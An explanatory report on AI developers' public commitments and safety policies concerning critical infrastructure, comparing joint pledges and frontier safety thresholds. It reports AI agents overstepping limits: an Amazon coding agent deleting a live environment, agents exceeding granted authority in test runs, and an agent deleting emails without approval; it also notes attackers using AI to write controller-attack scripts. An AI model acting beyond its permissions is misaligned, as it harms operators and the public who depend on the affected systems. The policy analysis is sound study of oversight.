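# Responsible deployment commitments by AI developers whose models can affect critical infrastructure

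## How can an AI model affect critical infrastructure, and what counts as a commitment?

Responsible deployment commitments are public promises by the makers of artificial intelligence (AI) models about how they will test, release and supervise those models. The promises matter most where a model could attack, run or bring down a power grid, a bank, a hospital or the software they depend on. Some are a sentence in a blog post, while others become contract clauses that a customer can enforce in court. Judging their value requires some understanding of how a model can harm such systems and who could have prevented it.

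Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, finance, hospitals and communications. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists 55 "national critical functions" whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy or public health. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a volunteer project that began in September 2026, narrows the list to nine groups of functions on which lives directly depend, including electricity, water, medical care and internet access but not finance. Its main concern is the small or rural organisations it calls "cyber-poor", which lack the money, staff or information to defend themselves.

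An operator is an organisation that runs an essential service, such as a water company or an air traffic authority, whether or not it uses AI. A developer is a company that trains a model and decides on its release, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the group keeps changing. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps using software tools, so it can type a command that a chatbot would only suggest to an engineer. A company can be both a developer and an operator. Amazon, for example, develops AI tools and also runs the cloud servers on which many other operators depend.

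### How far AI has entered operations

In *Load-Bearing*, a December study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that critical sectors increasingly rely on AI for core operations, including managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to many cyber threats that they still struggle with. AI also depends on critical infrastructure, because its data centres need power, water and telecommunications. As AI displaces staff, fewer people remain who could step in during a failure. They call for building in safeguards now, before it becomes too expensive to reverse course.

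Surveys indicate roughly how widely infrastructure operators use AI. According to Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), 62% of utilities deploy AI at scale, counting the 45% with broad deployment across several sites and the 17% that call their deployment mature. Cisco sells equipment to such firms, and "industrial AI" includes much software that is far less capable than a frontier model. Adoption of AI agents is at an earlier stage. Deloitte found that 20% of energy, resources and industrial companies make at least moderate use of agents and 71% plan to deploy them within two years, but only 25% report a mature way of governing them. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, likewise argues that adoption is outpacing security monitoring in industrial plants, though Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial security.

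Pendleton and colleagues compare a bank with a utility to show why this matters more in some places than in others. When a model fails at a bank, a customer might get a needless fraud alert. A failure in a utility's AI-run controls could leave whole neighbourhoods without electricity or water. The comparison is useful but a bit too neat. It pairs a model that only issues alerts with one that moves physical equipment, and a bank can fail in much worse ways than a needless alert, as several did in November 2026. An operator can probably learn more from what a model's output can trigger, and whether anyone has time to stop it, than from the sector.

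### Five ways a model can disturb an essential system

Someone can use a model to attack critical infrastructure, or an AI agent can act beyond its instructions. A model built into operations can give wrong outputs, and one that operators depend on can fail or become unavailable. A model can also discover a weakness that many systems share. These risks call for different precautions from different people, and a developer's commitments can address some of the risks much better than others.

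The most familiar way an AI model can affect critical infrastructure is through an attack. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory from August, describes an ongoing case in which unidentified attackers used AI to write scripts against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and machinery. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools and targeted facilities that included energy, water, chemical and food sites. The weaknesses they exploited were already public, but AI removed much of the skill and time needed to exploit them. The agencies judged that the attackers were scouting and preparing for later disruption, so this is evidence of a growing threat but not yet of damage. Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026), published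 in October, reports research that also suggests the threat is growing.

A developer can train its model to refuse such work and can close the accounts of people who attempt it. But these attackers drew on public information and open-source code, and the surest defence was for the operator to take the controller off the internet. Many operators do not know that their controllers are online. Brian Proctor, head of an industrial security-testing firm, says in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) that an outside vendor has often created the exposure. The vendor could therefore have prevented the harm too, but an AI company's commitments do not bind the vendor.

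An AI agent can do damage without an attacker. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing service went down for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of what four people told the Financial Times. The service helped customers manage their cloud costs, and the outage mostly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The same decision about a hospital's records system would have been more serious.

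Amazon rejects this account, blaming user error and calling the presence of an AI tool a coincidence. Fortune (2026) adds that internal Amazon documents seen by other news organisations originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference to AI later disappeared. The dispute is also about who has to change something. If the agent misjudged the task, its developer should have made it ask before deleting anything. If the engineers gave it too much access, the people who set permissions on that system have to tighten them. Calling the incident "user error" moves the duty from the tool's maker to its user, an awkward distinction here because Amazon was both.

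SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports an October study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. It also describes a case in which a researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for approval. The agent apparently lost that instruction when it condensed a large inbox to fit its working memory, and it began deleting emails. The test rate is weak evidence of how often an agent with narrow permissions on a live grid would overstep. Still, it suggests that operators should rely on permissions the agent cannot exceed and treat written instructions as a weaker safeguard.

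An AI model can disrupt critical infrastructure through wrong outputs, even without an attacker or a runaway agent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a planning system, SMART, that recommends schedules using about 200 streams of data, such as weather, flight paths and controller staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026). A bad recommendation might send more aircraft towards a region than its controllers can handle. This example is hypothetical, but SMART did come under suspicion on 13 November 2026, when the FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, three days after extending the system to all 22 of its en route regions. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reported that officials ruled the system out and pointed to ageing air traffic control equipment.

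Operators are first responsible for preventing this kind of harm, since they decide where a model is used and what its output may trigger. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) offers grid operators a five-step method in which they first identify gaps in their own operations and then look for AI applications to fill them. Developers can help by stating plainly which uses they have never tested.

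A model can also disrupt critical infrastructure by becoming unavailable. Suppose an ambulance service sorts emergency calls with a model that runs in a distant data centre. If the data centre loses power or the developer retires that version of the model, the dispatchers have to go back to a paper procedure that half of them have never used. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions at data centres can put vital national functions at risk. In HSToday's *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky, one of the Carnegie authors, lists five sectors that any working model depends on: information technology, critical manufacturing, energy, telecommunications and water. A blackout could therefore disable a model that a grid operator wanted to use to restore power.

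The United States does not formally recognise AI as critical infrastructure. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the sector therefore lacks the information sharing, asset mapping and protection standards its role requires. The group wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Meanwhile, a developer can give notice before it retires a model and keep a substitute running, and an operator can practise working without the model. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a "Day Without Internet" drill for small operators, and a similar drill could simulate a day without the model. However, a developer that withdraws a dangerous model to keep one commitment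 may leave operators without a system they depend on.

The remaining danger comes from weaknesses that many systems share. Once a model finds a flaw in widely used software, anyone who learns of it can attack every organisation that runs the software, and all of those organisations need to repair it at about the same time. A flaw in a common form of cryptography would spread the problem further. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 internal staff, to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, an Anthropic model first released only to selected organisations. In mid-November, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages, and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency went down. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked these failures to botched patches, which would mean that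 the repairs caused them without any attack. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats a congressional official's remark that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than their systems could take.

The evidence is second-hand, from a spokesperson and from reports of what banks and the agency told Congress. It also does not explain every failure that month. When Edwards (2026) wrote *FAA ground stop has exposed just how vulnerable US is to sabotage*, officials had found no common cause linking the grounded flights to the other outages.

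People in the industry disagree about whether anyone did wrong. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance sees a necessary phase, like closing a bridge to repair a crack before the bridge falls. AI developers can influence how quickly the people who must fix flaws learn of them, software makers can release better-tested patches, and operators can try each patch on a copy of the system first. That last step takes time, and attackers may strike before it is finished. The August advisory on industrial controllers tells operators to patch as soon as possible and also to test every update before using it, but a rural water company with one technician will struggle to do both.

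### From intent to obligation

Commitments about these risks vary widely in strength. For example, a fictional developer, Halden AI, might worry that its next model could help someone take over the controllers in a water plant. Halden, or a legislature, could address that worry at four levels.

| Level | The promise | Who can act if Halden breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | "We believe powerful AI must never endanger the water supply." | Nobody, since no particular act would clearly break it |
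| Specific commitment | "Before we release a frontier model to the public, an outside laboratory will test whether it can take over water-plant controllers, and we will publish the result." | Anyone can point to the breach, but nobody can compel Halden to keep its word on the strength of the promise alone |
| Contractual term | "Halden shall give the Utility the laboratory's result 30 days before moving the Utility to a new model. If it fails to, the Utility may leave without penalty and recover that year's fees." | The utility that signed |
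| Legal obligation | "No developer shall offer a frontier model in this state until an approved laboratory has tested whether it can take over water-plant controllers. The regulator may fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach." | The regulator, and a court if Halden refuses to pay |

Companies tend to use "commitment" for both statements of intent and specific commitments. Both are public promises about the company's own conduct, and neither has to be legally binding. An outsider can check only the specific kind, such as a promise to run a particular test before release. An obligation is a duty that a regulator, court or contracting party can enforce, whether it comes from law or a contract.

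Enforceable commitments also have weaknesses. The contract protects one utility but not the water company in the next town, which buys no AI and would still suffer the attack. The two parties can also change the contract without telling anyone. The statute binds every developer that does business in the state, including those that never promised anything, but it covers only what its definitions include, and it depends on a regulator that can tell a serious test from a token one. Even the vague statement has some use, since employees and journalists can quote it back to the company.

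A single document often mixes these levels, sometimes within a paragraph, so readers need to assess each sentence separately. "We aim to" and "we believe" usually mark intent, while "we will", followed by an act and a date, marks something a company can visibly fail to do.

### What a promise about deployment leaves out

Halden's specific commitment leaves a gap because it applies only when the company decides to "release a frontier model to the public". Deployment usually means making a model available to people outside the company. Developers train and test a model before then, and may also use it internally well before any customer sees it. Halden could train the model, run it as an agent on its own network and use it to look for flaws in other people's software without the outside test and without breaking its commitment. It could even give the model to a few chosen banks and accurately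 say that it had not released it to the public.

Deployment commitments are most likely to miss the dangers from overstepping agents and newly found flaws, because both can arise before a launch. Amazon engineers were using Kiro internally when the 13-hour outage began. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began during testing.

Halden could close most of the gap by tying its promise to what the model can access: "Before a frontier model can act on any computer outside a sealed test environment, for customers or for our own staff, an outside laboratory will test it." This would be more demanding, because the laboratory would have to come in earlier, perhaps several times, and testing a half-trained model may reveal little about the finished one. The promise would also depend on how well the test environment is sealed, which Halden would judge for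 itself.

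## What have AI companies jointly promised governments?

Halden AI, the fictional developer, made its promise alone, but real developers have also made joint promises, usually at an event hosted by a government or a head of state. The five most relevant here are the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the accord signed at the White House in September 2026, the Paris Call of November 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026.

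A joint pledge has one advantage over a single company's promise. If all the rivals accept the same expensive test, none of them loses customers by running it. But the least willing company can hold out for weaker wording, so the text needs a close reading.

Six questions help in assessing a commitment: who must act, what they must do, what triggers the duty, when they must do it by, what evidence they must show, and what follows a breach. Halden's commitment to an outside test for attacks on water-plant controllers is clear on most of these. Halden must act, the planned public release triggers the test and sets the deadline, and the published result is the evidence. The commitment is weak only on the last question, because Halden would face no penalty for a breach beyond damage to its reputation. Most of the joint pledges do worse on these six questions.

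### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and apply AI to large problems such as climate change. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September.

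The testing commitment comes fairly close to covering infrastructure. The companies agreed to examine how much a model could help someone find and exploit software flaws, and what happens when a model has tools, "including the capacity to control physical systems". A valve in a water plant is a physical system, so a company that took the commitment seriously would have tested for the kind of attack that worried Halden.

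The promise applied only to major public releases, so, like Halden's, it left out internal use. It also covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", for which the examples included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, almost every new model from a leading company now qualifies. If it means the day of release, a model qualifies only if it is more powerful than every existing one, and under the promise a company could sell a slightly weaker model to a grid operator without testing it. Researchers have since scored the companies on these commitments, and the scores varied widely.

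The second pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. The sixteen companies that signed were a more international group, including Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a frontier safety policy explaining how it would test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. The policies were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

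Each company also had to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below them. This went well beyond the 2023 commitments, because the companies accepted a deadline, a document whose publication anyone could check, and a condition under which they would stop. But each company decides which risks count as severe and sets its own thresholds, so it could keep the Seoul promise with a policy that never mentions an attack on a power grid.

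### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a lunch at the White House. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Elon Musk (xAI, now part of SpaceX). Semafor and Politico reported that Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft, and that Huang and administration officials helped shape it (cited in Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

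The companies agreed to four layers of controls, described in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. The second is an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure any problems are fixed. The third is an external auditor, engaged by the company, that makes its own assessment of the controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone else and must ensure that the company resolves what they find.

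If Halden had signed and its next model learned during training to break into industrial controllers, the controls should detect the new ability. If they missed it because nobody had written a test for that type of controller, the internal team should notice the missing test. The auditor is there in case the team is careless or under pressure to approve a launch, and the board committee is there in case managers ignore the auditor. The design resembles the way banks divide responsibility between business units, risk managers and auditors. Its weakness is that every layer depends on someone having decided what the controls should look for. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, but the accord has no common list of tests.

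The first layer contains the wording most relevant to infrastructure. In ANI's paraphrase, the controls must cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The reference to training closes much of the gap in Halden's promise and in the 2023 commitments. The accord would cover a model that escaped its test environment and broke into another company's servers, even if no customer had ever used it. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face probably made such cases hard to leave out.

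The word "unintended" is ambiguous, though. An agent that deletes a utility's database against its instructions has clearly accessed a system in an unintended way. If a criminal tells a model to attack a water plant and the model complies, the criminal intended the access but the developer did not, so the answer depends on whose intentions count. A developer that deliberately uses its model to look for flaws in other people's software may fall outside the clause. Monitoring for cybersecurity risks would still apply in all these cases, but a duty to monitor an ability is weaker than a duty to prevent its use.

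The accord also omits several ways AI can disrupt an essential service. The companies did not promise to warn operators before withdrawing a model, or to tell software makers about newly found flaws within a set time. A wrong recommendation to a grid operator might count as a failure of "alignment", a model's tendency to act as its developer intends, but only on a broad reading.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were both at the lunch where the others agreed on the text, according to Stan. Both companies had joined the 2023 and 2024 pledges, so they have no general objection to signing such pledges. Their absence matters more for infrastructure than for most other subjects because they run the two largest cloud businesses, which many operators depend on. If a hospital uses an OpenAI or Anthropic model through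 Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, a signatory is responsible for the model, but a non-signatory is responsible for the servers and much of the access control.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had previously promised to. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Amodei said on the day of the signing that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

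### The deadlines of 3 December

The September text had no dates. Trump then created a task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the accord under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five of the deadlines, which fit the four layers as follows.

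| Layer | What the company must do, and by when | What still has no date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027 | When the full set of controls must be working |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 | When the team must finish its first check, and how soon the company must fix what it finds |
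| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must start or finish an assessment |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 | When the committee must act on what it learns |

These are mostly deadlines for getting organised. A company could meet all five and still have no audit result by the summer of 2027, or ever, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. One of the five is a promise to announce further dates. The deadline for the board committee is weaker than the others, because a company that aimed to hold a meeting and failed has arguably met it.

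The order is also a little odd, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. There may be a good reason for this, since an experienced auditor could tell a company that its draft standards are too vague to test. But the auditor could also have nothing to audit for the first month or two. Each company writes its own internal standards, so the six auditors might end up measuring different things.

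Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether the companies have met the deadlines, because the roadmap is the only item a company has to announce. A company can form a team, sign a contract with an auditor or convene a committee without telling anyone, unless the task force asks. Still, the dates are an improvement, because from 1 January 2027 it will be possible to say that a signatory is late, which it was not in October.

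### Paris and Dumfries House

While the task force was working on the American accord, France convened a different group. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate" ("AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth", November 2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

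OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris, but Google and Meta did not, and neither the United States nor China took part. Microsoft promised outside testing in Paris but did not promise an external auditor in Washington, while Google and Meta promised the auditor but not the testing. No company has to explain such choices, and a utility that buys models from several developers would need to track which promises each has made.

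The shared alerts could be the part of the Paris Call that most helps protect infrastructure. If one developer's agent breaks into a hospital network, a prompt alert could help other developers look for the same behaviour in their own models. The usefulness of these alerts depends on what counts as "serious" and how soon a company must send one. "Where appropriate" is also open to interpretation, so a company that skips a test can say that testing was not appropriate.

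The newest and vaguest pledge is a set of ten principles that grew out of a meeting of AI leaders, which King Charles III convened at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, turned the talks into the principles. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part in the work, along with academics, officials and charities. Ditchley says the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system.

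Accounts differ on whether any company signed the Dumfries House principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) cites an AI Weekly report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources described the companies' involvement as "voluntary support". The second account better fits Ditchley's announcement, which names participants and contributors but no signatories. It is safer to say that the companies helped write the principles and that some, such as OpenAI, publicly welcomed them.

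*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), from the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, prints all ten headings. They include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". Few people would disagree with either, and a company is unlikely to admit breaking one. KBY Technologies makes the same complaint about the promise that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", which almost any product can meet because nobody has defined the test.

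Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), drawing on Politico, describes "practical implications" attached to each principle, which are a bit more concrete than the headings. One is that anyone affected by a momentous decision involving AI, such as one about their health or a court case, should be able to appeal to a human. This would help a patient whom a model had placed too low on a waiting list, but it would do little for a town that had lost its electricity, because a blackout can't be reversed on appeal.

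### Six questions for each pledge

The table puts the five pledges through the same questions as Halden's promise. For the September accord, it includes the dates added in December.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | September 2026 accord | Paris Call, November 2026 | Dumfries House, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Seven companies at first, more later | Sixteen companies at first, more later | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI | Six countries and ten companies | Nobody in particular |
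| What must they do? | Test models, report on them and keep six other commitments | Publish a safety policy and follow it | Set up controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | Arrange outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts | Respect ten broad principles |
| What triggers it? | For testing, a major public release of a model beyond the "current" frontier | For a halt, a risk that the company cannot keep below its own threshold | Training or deploying a frontier model | For alerts, a serious incident | Nothing specific |
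| By when? | No fixed date | February 2025 for the policy | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 for the first steps | No date | No date |
| What evidence must they show? | A public report on each significant new model | The policy, and public information on how they apply it | A public roadmap, and reports to the board committee | The alerts themselves | None |
| What follows a breach? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No reported penalty | No penalty |

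The last row is the same for every pledge, so the pledges differ mainly in how easily an outsider could notice a breach. Breaches of the Seoul pledge are the easiest to notice, because anyone who looks for a policy can see that it is missing. The September accord requires more procedures than Seoul did but less public proof that they work. The auditor's findings go to the board, and the public has to trust that the board will act on them.

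Almost none of these commitments mention critical infrastructure. It is not named in the 2023 and 2024 texts, the areas listed in the September accord, the reported terms of the Paris Call or the ten Dumfries House headings. The closest references are to "physical systems" in 2023, "technical systems" in the accord, and "the physical world as well as the digital" in a Dumfries House principle that extends the other nine to both. According to Thesis9, infrastructure does appear in the practical implications of the Dumfries House Principles, but the term refers to data centres, which may not be sustainable if companies build them without involving local communities. That concern is reasonable, but it is about AI's use of a town's power and water rather than what a model might do to those supplies.

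General wording has some advantages. A developer that tests for hacking in general will catch much of what threatens a power company, since attackers often enter through ordinary office software. And if the pledges listed a few protected sectors, companies might ignore the rest. But industrial controllers differ from office computers, and a company can pass a broad cybersecurity test without trying its model on an industrial controller. Naming infrastructure would at least oblige someone to ask operators, who have no role in any of the five pledges, which tests they need.

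Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have noticed the omission. In November, they wrote to Clayton asking for federal action to protect critical infrastructure, banks and widely used software from AI-enabled attacks. LaCasse reports that they wanted the government to speed up defensive AI tools and set strong security standards for autonomous agents. The task force's December deadlines cover neither the tools nor the standards.

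### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the September accord would be "morally binding", which mostly implies that it is not legally binding. Taken literally, the phrase adds very little, because any sincere promise is morally binding. The person who made it would do wrong to break it without a good excuse, and the people who relied on it would have a fair complaint, but no court could order the promise kept.

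The accord has no penalties. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force overseeing the accord has no statutory authority, meaning Congress has given it no powers of its own, such as the power to demand documents or impose fines. In October the task force nevertheless told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It remains unclear how the government would respond to such a failure. LaCasse calls the December deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing them.

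A promise without penalties can still influence a company that fears other consequences, such as losing customers and staff or provoking a law. Rugaber and colleagues report that a few hours before he signed, the president promised that the government would not limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails". That gave companies less reason to fear a law. But the companies acknowledged in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Democrats will lead the next Congress. A signatory that ignores its own deadlines would give legislators a good argument for codifying the steps sooner.

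There is also some evidence that political pressure has worked. About nine weeks after signing a page that contained no dates, all six companies accepted deadlines, although no law required them to. This was a fairly small concession because some of the deadlines are soft.

The accord's first test comes in January. If one of the six companies has announced its roadmap by then but has not hired an auditor, Clayton could telephone the company, the president could criticise it in public, and its rivals could point out that they had kept their promises. A water company that relies on the AI company's model could not sue over the accord, because it is not a party to it. But it could write the promise to hire an auditor into its next contract with the AI company, which would make that promise enforceable.

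## When do companies' own safety policies require them to hold back a model?

The Seoul pledge left each company to write its own frontier safety policy, and that policy determines whether the company has promised to hold back a model that could attack a power grid. METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

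Most of these policies rest on a promise to add safeguards before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Whether a company must hold back a model therefore depends largely on how the company describes the ability and who decides whether the model has it.

### From a named harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three areas in which OpenAI thinks a model could cause "severe harm": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

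For each area, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes a known kind of attack significantly easier, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat.

OpenAI then tests the model, starting with automated tests. It decides beforehand what score would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker would try to get around refusals, and they give it the best available tools. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which compares them with the threshold.

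If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on how it could cause severe harm and which safeguards would prevent that. For a model that is good at hacking, OpenAI might train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts for signs of an attack, or give access only to trusted customers. The advisory group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The company keeps a record of the group's reasoning, and for major releases it promises to publish its test results and its reasons, with any redactions it thinks necessary.

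### The thresholds for cyberattacks

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI must then tighten its own security. It must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against the model acting on its own before it uses the model on a large scale inside the company.

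A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI says such a model could lead to catastrophe through the hacking of "military or industrial systems", the threshold's closest reference to infrastructure. At this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

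The halt is less strict than it sounds, because OpenAI writes the specification that ends it. The safeguards must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a document alone would not be enough. But OpenAI never states how confident it must be that they work, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch's critical review of the 2025 text. The review concludes that the text "isn't much of a commitment".

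OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, before the update was ready, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported eleven days later that the rewriting was under way. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, but some work on Astra continued under stricter isolation and monitoring. Continuing that work is consistent with OpenAI's promise to halt only if the new measures count as the specification the framework lacked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later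 with added protections.

A threshold written around hardened targets is a poor guide to the danger for the worst-protected infrastructure, such as a controller that a rural water company has left on the internet. A model that could break into thousands of such controllers but not into a hardened target like a bank might miss the first half of the High threshold and would certainly miss Critical. It could still reach High for automating the exploitation of real flaws, so the gap is only partial.

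Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks in version 3.4, which has been in place since July and is listed as current on a page last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and one concerns AI that automates research. METR's comparison lists "Cyber Operations" among the subjects of the earlier version 2.2.

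Anthropic covers "cyber offense" in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy a Californian law. OpenAI has a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers for cyberattacks. But OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, whereas Anthropic's main policy leaves cyberattacks to the Frontier Compliance Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, noted in February that every member's published framework treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but acknowledged that setting and testing thresholds for them can be difficult (Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026)).

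The other three companies describe their thresholds more generally, at least in the passages that METR quotes. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets "critical capability levels" at the minimum a model would need to do so. Meta looks at whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an ability that attackers can already get elsewhere may not count. Microsoft rates a model's abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and describes the levels in words to keep them flexible. By contrast, xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but the company still has to choose a test that resembles a real attack.

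The table shows the five companies' positions. The last three rows are based on METR's December 2025 comparison, and those companies may have revised their policies since.

| Company | Threshold for cyberattacks | Before release | Before further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: can exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | At High, tighten security. At Critical, halt until it has specified adequate safeguards, and then apply them |
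| Anthropic | None in its main policy | No condition specific to cyberattacks | No condition specific to cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind | The minimum abilities needed to cause severe harm, with cyberattacks among the risks | Hold the release if safeguards are inadequate | Halt if safeguards are inadequate |
| Meta | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, including a cyberattack | Hold the release if safeguards are inadequate | Stop if the risk is critical and Meta cannot reduce it |
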